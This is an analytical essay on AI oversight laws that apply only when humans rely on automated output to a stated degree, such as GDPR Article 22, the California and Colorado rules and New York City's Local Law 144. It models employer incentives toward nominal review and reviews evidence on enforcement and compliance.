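# AI oversight rules that depend on how much humans rely on the output, and the incentives they create

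## What it means for a rule to depend on reliance

Many laws on automated decisions apply only when a person or an organisation relies on a computer's output to a stated degree. Such a condition is a reliance trigger. Two employers can buy the same software and get the same score for the same person, but the law may regulate only one of them because they used the score differently. Reliance triggers appear in data protection, employment and consumer law in Europe and the United States. Depending on the jurisdiction, an organisation that meets the condition must give notice, commission an independent audit of the tool for bias, let a person reconsider the decision, or, in the European Union, find a special legal ground before automating the decision.

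Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant. Recruiting software scored her 40 out of 100, two interviewers gave her 72 and 74, and the recruiter averaged the three scores to get 62, below the pass mark of 65. This case adds numbers to an example in the August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), where an employer weights an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores. The draft treats this as a regulated use, and the employer must give the candidate a written account of the part the score played. New York City's hiring law would seem not to cover the same rejection, because the score does not outweigh the other criteria. Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* notes that such an employer appears to be free to use the tool without a bias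 audit.

Different rules can apply when only the recruiter's habits change. If the software's score counts for 40% and each interviewer's for 30%, the applicant's combined score is 59.8, the employer still rejects her, and New York's rule applies. If the recruiter instead discards everyone with a software score below 50 before any interviews, she is still rejected, and European law on "solely automated" decisions very probably applies as well. She gets the same letter each time, so the three rejections look identical to her.

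### From "solely" to "more than trivial"

Legislators have picked very different degrees of reliance. From narrow to broad, the main wordings are these:

- "Solely automated": Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the UK version, which Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) sets out.
- "Replace or substantially replace" human decision-making: California's privacy regulations, in the wording that Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes.
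- "Weighted more than any other criterion": New York City's rule for employers, in the NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023).
- "Substantial factor": Connecticut's 2026 act on employment tools, according to ZwillGen's *Where AI & Privacy Intersect* (2026), and Colorado's first AI act of 2024, according to a vendor guide by GLACIS (2026).
- More than trivial (a "non-de minimis factor" that also affects the outcome): the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the 2024 act before it ever took effect.

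The California and Colorado rules both start to apply on 1 January 2027. New York's has applied since July 2023.

This order is approximate, because "solely" covers more than the word suggests. Under European regulators' guidelines, which Shoosmiths quotes, human intervention that is only a token gesture does not count. A decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk signs whatever the screen shows. The higher standard is usually called meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to decide otherwise. California's definition includes a similar standard, and the law firm ZwillGen concludes that the two regimes have largely the same effect.

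The European and Californian tests depend on the quality of the reviewer, while New York's depends mostly on the relative weight given to the software's output, so neither kind of test covers every case the other does. A competent recruiter who gives the software the largest single weight falls under New York's rule and probably outside California's. A recruiter who gives it equal weight without understanding the score might well fall under California's rule and outside New York's. The rules in Colorado and Connecticut are broader. As ZwillGen reads those statutes, even genuine and independent human review does not necessarily exempt a tool from regulation.

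New York City sits at two points on the scale, because it applies a much broader test to its own agencies' tools than to those of private employers. Agencies must report tools that "make or assist in making decisions", according to the *LL35 Report 2025* from the city's technology office (NYC OTI, 2026). Their duty is lighter than the employers', though, because they only have to report.

### Why legislators want such a limit

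Without a reliance condition, a law could cover even simple tools. Colorado's basic definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT, the term in both the Colorado and California rules) covers computed output that somebody uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. That definition alone could include a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience. Requiring notices and appeals for every such tool would cost a lot and protect hardly anyone.

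The statutes therefore exempt some tools. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* excludes tools such as junk email filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases, as long as they do not do the deciding. Colorado exempts calculators and spell-checking, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and involve no machine learning. Under its law, "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" also do not count as material influence.

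Lists of harmless tools have a weakness because people can use those tools in harmful ways. An employer can decide promotions with a spreadsheet. The National Law Review notes that an earlier draft of California's regulations gave that example, and that under the final text a spreadsheet can still be covered if it replaces human decision-making. Unlike a list, a reliance trigger can cover or exempt the same spreadsheet depending on how it is used.

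Business groups have pressed for the limit to be tight. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, told Colorado that its broad wording could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations, and that its threshold was significantly lower than California's. An earlier draft of California's rule, from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, was broader and covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the right to opt out should reach only significant decisions made without human involvement. California's governor also urged caution, and the National Law Review says the narrower final definition reflects those concerns. These arguments come from interested parties. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf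 of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no figures on compliance costs, but nobody else seems to have measured them either, including the business groups.

The other reason is respect for human judgment. A competent person who really decides can consider circumstances that the software has no data on, and can answer for the result. On this view, the human is already the safeguard, and extra rules belong where that safeguard is missing. A narrow trigger then rewards organisations for giving humans a real role. Shoosmiths observes that organisations have had an incentive to keep their processing outside Article 22, and that one important way to do so is to build in significant human involvement. Crenshaw argues against broad triggers on similar grounds, saying that an employer has less reason to pay for a careful reviewer if the tool stays regulated however careful the reviewer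 is.

That seems right, but the reward encourages careful review only if a regulator can distinguish it from nominal review, which costs less. Nominal review is human review that exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome.

### Limits based on stakes or on the type of system

A legislature can also limit a rule by what is at stake for the person. Colorado's act covers only decisions in listed areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. In practice most rules triggered by reliance also have a limit of this kind, so an organisation has no duty unless its use of AI meets both conditions. Stakes have the advantage of being visible to the person affected, since a rejected applicant knows that she applied for a job even if she does not know how much the recruiter relied on the AI.

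Some laws apply regardless of how much humans rely on a system's output. ZwillGen gives the example of Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires an online platform that suspends someone's account for breaking its terms to give reasons, whether or not software was involved, and to disclose any use of automation. The duty to give reasons therefore also covers decisions in which software played almost no part.

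Rules that limit AI by type of system regulate the product, so a developer can often know at the time of sale whether they apply. That makes them easier to plan for, but they fit the harm less well, because a crude points table can shut someone out of a job as effectively as a large neural network. The National Law Review describes Colorado as having moved from regulating "high risk" AI systems, as the EU's AI Act does, to regulating tools that materially influence a decision. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2024 act's "substantial factor" test already depended on reliance.

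### Why reliance is hard to observe

To rely on an output is to let it make a difference, so the natural definition is counterfactual. Hold everything else about the case fixed, reverse the output, and ask whether the decision changes. If it does, the output was decisive: without it, the decision would have been different. ("Without it" here means with the opposite output in its place. Simply deleting the output would miss a reviewer who copies everything and who would, by luck, have reached the same answer unaided.)

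D(1) is the decision the reviewer would reach if the tool's output were "accept", and D(0) is the decision they would reach if it were "reject". The output is decisive when D(1) and D(0) differ. A reviewer's reliance on the tool over a run of cases is the share of those cases in which the output is decisive.

Whether an output is decisive is different from how much weight it carries. A software score of 49 instead of 40 would have raised the applicant's average to 65, enough to pass, so the score was decisive for her even though it weighed no more than either interviewer's. Another candidate, with 30 and 35 from the interviewers, would fail even with a perfect 100 from the software. The tool and the weights are the same for both candidates, but only the first failed because of the software's score. A rule based on weight therefore misses some decisive outputs and covers some that changed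 nothing.

Only one of D(1) and D(0) ever happens. The recruiter saw a score of 40, so nobody saw what the recruiter would have done with a 49. If the recruiter used a fixed formula, one could recalculate the result with the other score, but most recruiters do not work from a formula. They read the score and the CV and then decide, and they may not know how much the score influenced them.

The employer's files hold the output and the outcome, but agreement between the two does not measure reliance. Suppose a tool and a reviewer classify the same yes/no cases independently, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, both will be right in about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong in about 1 (0.1 × 0.1). A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so they also agree when both are wrong. They therefore agree in about 82% of cases, even though neither influenced the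 other.

The agreement rate rises as the tool and the human become more accurate. If each is 95% accurate, they agree in 90.5% of cases. Agreement is also high when almost everyone gets the same answer, as in hiring. A tool and a recruiter that each reject 95% of applicants at random, independently of each other, also agree in 90.5% of cases. Agreement rises further if the same misleading CV leads both to make the same error.

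Agreement rates can conceal real copying. If the 90% reviewer copies the tool in half the cases and thinks independently in the rest, agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 91%. Agreement would also be 91% if the reviewer copied nothing and both the reviewer and the tool were right a little over 95% of the time. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need to know how well each performs alone. The override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the output, has the same defect because it is 100% minus the agreement rate.

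Long runs of agreement are still some evidence of a reviewer's habits. ZwillGen warns that a human who never departs from the system's recommendation may support an inference of rubber-stamping. The arithmetic supports this, since two independent judges, each 90% accurate, would agree in 20 cases out of 20 only about 2% of the time. But such a run is little evidence of whether the score caused one particular applicant's rejection.

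Colorado's regulators faced this problem. Their October 2026 draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it matched the outcome. Crenshaw objects that this "conflates correlation with causation", since it also covers a reviewer who reached the same answer independently. The objection is logically sound. In the 90% example, the presumption would apply to 82% of the decisions of a reviewer whom the tool never influenced. But the draft let organisations rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, so the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof.

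AI can also influence decisions through upstream filtering, which means choosing which cases or facts a human sees. In another example from Colorado's August draft, an employer uses a tool to choose 10 of 87 candidates for interview. The interviewers may judge those 10 with complete independence and even reject the candidate the tool ranked highest. But they never meet the other 77, so a high override rate among the 10 would not reflect the tool's influence over who got an interview.

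Outsiders can't easily tell how much recruiters rely on the score. ZwillGen notes that the vendor usually cannot determine how much weight a customer's staff give the output, and the applicant has only the letter she received. The employer could learn more, for instance by having recruiters write down a view before they see the score. But under a rule triggered by reliance, a record showing that the score changed decisions is also evidence that the law applies. If the employer doesn't record how much weight recruiters give the score, its files won't show whether the law applies.

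## How an organisation would respond: a worked example

A small cost model can show which response to a reliance trigger is cheapest for an organisation. All the figures in it are imaginary.

An employer gets 10,000 job applications a year, and its software scores every one. A law on automated decisions applies unless a person really decides. If the law applies, complying costs $60,000 a year in audits, notices and appeals. To stay outside the law, the employer can pay recruiters $45 an hour to spend 10 minutes reviewing each application, which costs $75,000 a year. Recruiters could also glance at each score for 10 seconds and click "confirm", which costs $1,250 a year in wages. This is nominal review, so the law still applies and the employer risks a fine, F. If p is the chance that the regulator catches it in a given year, the expected cost of nominal review is $1,250 + pF a year.

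With a fine of $500,000, nominal review is the cheapest of the three options until p reaches 11.75%, or about one catch every eight and a half years. Above that, the employer accepts coverage, because it costs $60,000 and real review costs $75,000. Real review beats coverage only if it takes less than 8 minutes per application, or if the reviewers catch errors worth more than the $15,000 difference.

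The value of those errors determines how well a narrow trigger rewards careful review. Suppose reviewers would catch errors worth $30,000 a year to the employer. Without any law, the employer wouldn't pay $75,000 for proper review. With the law, and with no way to fake a review, it would, because the net cost of $45,000 is below the cost of coverage. But if p is 4%, nominal review costs $21,250, so the employer would choose that instead. Proper review would then be the cheapest choice only if it caught errors worth more than $53,750.

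An employer's size also matters if coverage costs about the same for everyone. An employer with 2,000 applicants can review them all properly for $15,000, and faking the review saves money only if p is below 2.95%. With 100,000 applicants, proper review costs $750,000, so the largest employers have the least reason to review applicants properly.

### Six responses

Employers have other options as well. The table assumes the software licence costs $10,000 a year and screening an application by hand also takes 10 minutes. The chance of a fine, p, can differ from row to row.

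| Response | What the employer does | Yearly cost beyond the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Accept coverage | Pays for audits, notices and appeals | $60,000 |
| Review properly | Spends 10 minutes on each application | $75,000, less the value of errors caught |
| Review nominally | Spends 10 seconds on each application | $1,250 + pF |
| Leave weights unrecorded | Uses the score as before and writes nothing down about its weight | pF |
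| Move the AI upstream | Has software rank everyone and reviews the top 1,000 properly | $7,500 + pF |
| Give up the tool | Screens everyone by hand | $65,000, after saving the licence fee |

Undocumented weighting costs the employer little because it needs no extra staff, and it lowers p because the regulator has little to find. A less obvious drawback is that the employer can't easily learn whether the software improves its hiring. Undocumented weighting also combines well with nominal review.

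Moving the AI to an earlier stage is harder to criticise, because the remaining human review is real. The software rejects nobody, but staff never open the other 9,000 applications. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites an argument by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale that Article 22 of the GDPR may miss earlier automated steps because it focuses on the final decision. This gap is narrower if the software rejects applicants outright, since a regulator can treat that as a decision.

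Giving up the tool costs this employer slightly more than coverage. With 5,000 applicants, coverage would cost $27,500, and an employer unwilling to break the law might well drop the software. Dropping it is sometimes an improvement. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) recommends that organisations deliberately withhold AI assistance in some situations, such as when the system is very uncertain, because people who over-rely on it can do worse than they or the system would alone. But dropping the software is a loss if it was more accurate or fairer than the recruiters who replace it, or if it saved more time than its errors wasted. Careful employers also give it up first, while those willing to click through keep using it.

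### Why legal scholars expected nominal review

Crootof and colleagues describe adding a person to escape a costlier rule as regulatory arbitrage. They identify two more legal incentives for nominal review that the model leaves out. If liability falls on whoever was involved at the time, a reviewer can be held liable instead of the people who designed the system, even if the reviewer had no effective way to change the outcome. Adding a human also makes a decision harder to challenge on procedural grounds, including through due process claims against government agencies. Texas teachers won such a claim over an algorithm used to rate them, because nobody could see how it reached its conclusions.

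More broadly, they complain that lawmakers see a weakness in a machine and add a person, without asking what that person is supposed to do or could do. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combination of human and machine has problems of its own, so they want regulators to design rules for the whole system.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions or attached conditions to them, fourteen stressed human discretion, and only seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the "solely" wording may give organisations a reason to add superficial review. That reason is weaker where regulators disregard token reviewers, as under European guidelines.

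Green's other objection applies even to employers that review properly. He argues that people are mostly poor at judging when to overrule an algorithm. If so, reviewers' corrections may be worth very little, or reviewers may add new errors, and the $75,000 buys an exemption without better decisions. Human oversight then gives false reassurance and shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about scapegoating under UK and EU law.

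These arguments about incentives seem right to me, but they don't show how many organisations act on those incentives.

### What organisations do at other legal thresholds

Economists have measured similar behaviour where a rule takes effect at a numerical threshold. They look for "bunching", a cluster of cases just on the more favourable side of the threshold. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the method, which began with taxes and has spread to other fields. A reliance trigger resembles what this literature calls a notch, because the employer incurs the full $60,000 cost as soon as it crosses the threshold.

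French firms take on extra duties at 50 employees, including a works council and profit-sharing. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, found many firms with exactly 49 employees, which suggested that firms stay small to avoid the rules. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the welfare loss at under 1% of GDP if wages are flexible and over 5% if they can't fall.

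But those headcounts came from the firms' own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recounted the staff from payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting.

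Under-reporting headcount also helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with one rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49, even though the tax return isn't the legal measure of size. The legal headcount is hard to calculate and nobody publishes it, so unions and employees use the declared number, which they can see. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) conclude in the fuller working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, that the threshold may have only limited effects on growth, and that earlier cost estimates may be too high because they assumed that firms obeyed the law.

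This is the closest parallel to nominal review and undocumented weighting. The firms changed their records instead of what the law addressed, at little risk. The researchers could show this only because payroll data provided a second count, and there is no second measure of how much recruiters rely on a score.

Colombian public buyers can use quicker, less competitive procedures for purchases below certain values. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) found 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase limit than a smooth distribution would predict. That excess made up 86% of all purchases within 5% below the limit. The law ties the limit to the minimum wage, and the spike moved with that wage each January, so a preference for round numbers can't explain it.

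Here the avoidance changed real outcomes. Purchases bunched below the higher limit, where open tenders begin, attracted 3.52 bidders on average, compared with 6.97 for those just above it. Because buyers can enlarge a contract after awarding it, 46.2% of the bunched purchases still ended up above the limit. Buyers also switched procedures. When a pre-election ban cut direct contracting by 95%, small purchases rose by 18%. An employer might similarly move its software to an earlier stage of its decision process once a regulator starts checking final decisions.

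Neither study involves AI, and a numerical limit is easier to aim for than a phrase like "substantially replace". The studies suggest that organisations are likely to avoid triggering reliance-based rules where checks are weak, but they don't show how common this is.

### How the burden of proof changes the value of records

In the model, p depends on how often the regulator investigates and how often it then wins. Suppose the regulator has a 20% chance of investigating the employer each year. The table gives hypothetical probabilities that the employer loses an investigation, with the expected yearly fine in brackets.

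| Employer | Regulator must prove reliance | Employer must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews properly, no records | 5% ($5,000) | 90% ($90,000) |
| Reviews properly, keeps records | 2% ($2,000) | 10% ($10,000) |
| Reviews nominally, no records | 20% ($20,000) | 90% ($90,000) |
| Reviews nominally, keeps honest records | 90% ($90,000) | 95% ($95,000) |

Recording how much weight the AI's output was given takes one minute per application, which costs an employer $7,500 a year. If the regulator must prove reliance, the record saves a careful employer only $3,000, so that employer doesn't keep one. An employer whose review is only nominal doesn't keep one either, because an honest record would be evidence against it and add $70,000 in expected fines. As a result, the two employers' files look the same.

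If the employer must disprove reliance, the record saves the careful employer $80,000, so it is well worth paying for. The nominal reviewer can no longer protect itself by keeping no records. Its total cost rises to $91,250, which is more than the cost of accepting coverage. Colorado's draft presumption of influence would shift the burden in this way.

Research on accident law supports the general point. In *Burdens of Proof in Establishing Negligence*, Parisi and Frezza argue that people have little reason to record their own conduct if the law presumes they were careful, and more reason if it presumes they were negligent. A motorcyclist who must prove that he rode carefully may buy a dashcam, which gives him more reason to ride carefully. Parisi and Frezza would generally put the burden of proof on whoever can most easily produce truthful evidence. When the evidence is about how much staff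 rely on AI output, that is usually the employer.

Parisi and Frezza compare shifting the burden to a tax on the activity, and it acts like one in the model. The careful employer now pays $92,500 for review, records and the remaining risk of a fine, so it too would accept coverage unless its reviewers caught errors worth more than $32,500. The shift also doesn't help much if investigations are rare. At a 10% chance of investigation, nominal review costs $46,250 even with the burden reversed, and is again the cheapest of the three original choices. Employers would also have a reason to produce boilerplate records, so timestamps and storage that they can't alter later would matter.

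Economists disagree about where the burden should go. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that putting the burden on one party has the greatest effect on conduct when the conduct in dispute is the other party's. That would favour making the regulator prove reliance. But he takes the contest over evidence as given, and here the burden also affects whether the evidence exists. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden as a way to minimise litigation costs. On that view, an argument against a reversed burden is that every employer would pay for records, while the regulator would look at only a few.

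Even a careful employer may worry about what its records will reveal. *Investing in Private Evidence* (Guerra and Parisi, 2022) argues that people collect less evidence when opponents can demand to see it, as they generally can in US lawsuits. It cites a study by Miller and Tucker suggesting that hospitals cut their use of electronic records in states with rules on electronic discovery. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes the same fear among firms that might check their own pollution, and proposes making fines depend on how hard a firm investigated itself. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) examines a simpler version used by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which lowers punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they found themselves.

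### Other reasons to keep records

The model includes only one deterrent, the fine. A news story about 10-second reviews might cost an employer more than $500,000 in lost customers and applicants, which would make nominal review unprofitable at a much lower p. Some reviewers also have duties of their own. A doctor has to keep notes and can lose her licence, so she has more reason than a recruiter to record her judgment.

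Discrimination law applies whether or not the AI law does. Suppose the careful employer faces a 3% yearly chance of a discrimination claim in which good records would save it $400,000. That makes the records worth another $12,000 a year, enough to justify the $7,500 even when the regulator has to prove reliance. The same risk gives an employer whose recruiters approve the software's rejections without checking them another reason to keep no records, since records would show the lack of checking.

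Once a company expects a lawsuit, US law generally requires it to preserve relevant documents (a "litigation hold"), and a court can penalise it for destroying them. But a hold covers only documents that exist, so an employer that never wrote down how much the score counted has no record of that to preserve.

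## New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law regulates an "automated employment decision tool". Under the definition that Inside Privacy quotes, this is software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The definition also includes a reliance trigger, which is that the employer must use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

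An employer covered by the law must get a bias audit every year from an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from the final rule by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

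The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of the rule's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The impact ratio is 0.33, and Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using the tool as long as it published the figure. Discrimination law might still prohibit this, since US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the "four-fifths rule").

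The employer must also post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website and leave it there for six months after it last uses the tool. It must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, through the website, the job posting, mail or email. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

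Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day.

### How the city narrowed "substantially assist"

The department's rule gives "substantially" assisting a decision a narrower meaning than the ordinary one, under which a score that counts for a third of the decision might well qualify. After a first draft in September 2022, the department heard from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups, and in December it changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus". That second draft, *Proposed Rule Amendments*, already had the wording about relying "solely" on an output. The final rule of April 2023 kept the December approach, according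 to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. It also widened the list of techniques that count as machine learning, but an employer that gives the output too little weight is still not covered. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

Under the final rule, an employer meets the condition if it does any of the following:

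- relies solely on the output and considers nothing else
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment

The rule also applies to early screening, so an employer that uses a tool only to choose whom to interview needs a bias audit, even if humans make every final decision. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by using software only at the early stages. An employer that has software rank 10,000 applicants and opens only the top 1,000 applications would seem to rely solely on the software for the other 9,000.

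### Weights just above and just below half

Suppose an employer combines a software score with one interview score and rejects anyone whose total is below 65. If the software counts for 51% and the interview for 49%, the employer needs an audit, a public summary and a notice. If it swaps the two weights, it probably needs none of them.

The swap changes an applicant's total by 2% of the gap between her two scores. Someone who gets 40 from the software and 80 from the interviewer goes from 59.6 to 60.4 and fails either way. Someone who gets 40 and 90 goes from 64.5 to 65.5 and now passes, but few applicants will be that close to the pass mark.

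The limit is half of the total weight only when there are two criteria. The rule compares the output's weight with that of each of the other criteria separately, so the limit falls as the employer adds criteria.

| Weight of the software | Other criteria | More than any other? |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | One interview, 49% | Yes |
| 49% | One interview, 51% | No |
| 40% | Two interviewers, 30% each | Yes |
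| 40% | "Interview performance", 60% | No |
| 21% | Four others, 19.75% each | Yes |

The third and fourth rows can describe the same hiring process. Two interviewers' scores weighted at 30% each are two criteria, but if the employer averages them first and calls the result "interview performance", they become one criterion weighted at 60%. The rule doesn't define "criterion", so an employer may be able to leave its scope just by changing how it groups the scores.

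A score's formal weight can also differ a lot from its actual influence. Suppose software scores typically fall 20 points above or below their average, while interview scores typically fall within 5 points of theirs. If the software counts for 49% of the total and the interview for 51%, the software typically moves the total by 9.8 points (0.49 × 20) and the interview by only 2.55 (0.51 × 5). The software then largely determines who passes, although the interview has the larger weight.

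The rule's third situation, overruling, might catch some of these employers. If the software's score counts for 49% and the interviewer's for 51%, an applicant with 40 from the software and 85 from the interviewer gets 62.95 and fails, although she would have passed on the interview alone. It's unclear whether the software has "overruled" the interviewer. If it has, giving the software almost any weight would sometimes trigger the law, and the test of relative weight would be nearly redundant. At least one law firm, Fisher Phillips, reads the law more narrowly. It describes employers as outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role, and notes that bills in the state legislature would close this loophole.

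### What students found on 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues studied the law from a job seeker's perspective a few months after it took effect. They recruited 155 students from a lecture course at Cornell University, trained them for an hour, and had them search employers' websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles between 24 October and 9 November 2023. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for a bias audit and a notice. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers.

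The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything, which turned up two more audits. In the final count, 18 employers had audit reports and 13 had notices, but only 11 had both.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
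| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These counts may be somewhat low. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email. They also found the documents hard to locate, often giving up after clicking through 17 or more pages. That difficulty is itself a finding, because a candidate who can't find the audit in half an hour gets little from it.

The study doesn't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a public audit broke the law. Such an employer may not use an automated hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it keeps private. It may have notified candidates by email, or put the documents somewhere obscure. Only some of these break the law, but the employer's website can look the same in every case. Wright and colleagues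 call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer is violating the law because only the employer knows whether the law applies.

Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The employers' websites don't show how many of them used software in a way that triggered the law, so the share of those employers that published an audit is unknown. It would be 70% if the law applied to 20 employers and 7% if it applied to 200.

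Even the 14 may include employers that had no duty to publish. One employer in the sample posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Others posted statements that they didn't rely solely on such tools, apparently to show that they were exempt. That isn't enough for an exemption, because the law can also apply when a tool's output has more weight than any other factor.

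Later searches found more audits, but not many. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed about 25 companies by September 2024. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports, some posted by vendors and auditors, covering 116 separate audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and compared this with an industry estimate that over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. That comparison doesn't show how many companies the law covers either. Such software often includes automated scoring, but a company can use it just to store applications, or give its scores little weight.

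### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. One reason may be that calls were misrouted. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that a hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. But even a working hotline might not have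 brought in many more complaints, because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether they were scored or how much the score counted.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. This is good evidence that the department's checks were weak. It is very limited evidence about employers that avoid the law, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published a bias audit.

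Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department also seldom asked the city's technology office for help in deciding whether a tool was covered. More technical help would settle only part of the question, because an engineer can establish that a program produces scores but can't tell from the program how much weight recruiters give them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the complaints process, use the technology office more, interview employers, and watch demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the violations the auditors had flagged.

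Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, whereas Timko and Schmidt report the auditors' finding that it has this power but rarely uses it. The auditors' view looks stronger, since the department cited limited resources as its reason for relying on complaints.

### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In an autumn speech, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's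 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

It isn't clear that any of this has reached Local Law 144 yet. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reviewed the new administration's early cases in April. They involved delivery apps, hotel fees, subscriptions and employment agencies that charged illegal fees, and the paper doesn't mention the hiring law. More staff would raise the chance of catching a nominal review, but they wouldn't change the test of relative weight, so an employer that really uses a 49/51 weighting would still have little to fear.

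### Why so few employers published an audit

Employers may be using the tools but arranging or describing their decisions so that the law doesn't apply, which is the explanation that best fits the worry about reliance triggers. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told Columbia News Service that many employers take advantage of a loophole by claiming some human involvement. The best numbers come from the emails in the *Null Compliance* study, where 23 of the 26 employers that replied wrote that the law did not apply to them. But that answer could come from a company that has no tool, gives its tool little weight, or is mistaken or lying. The replies also come from a small, self-selected group.

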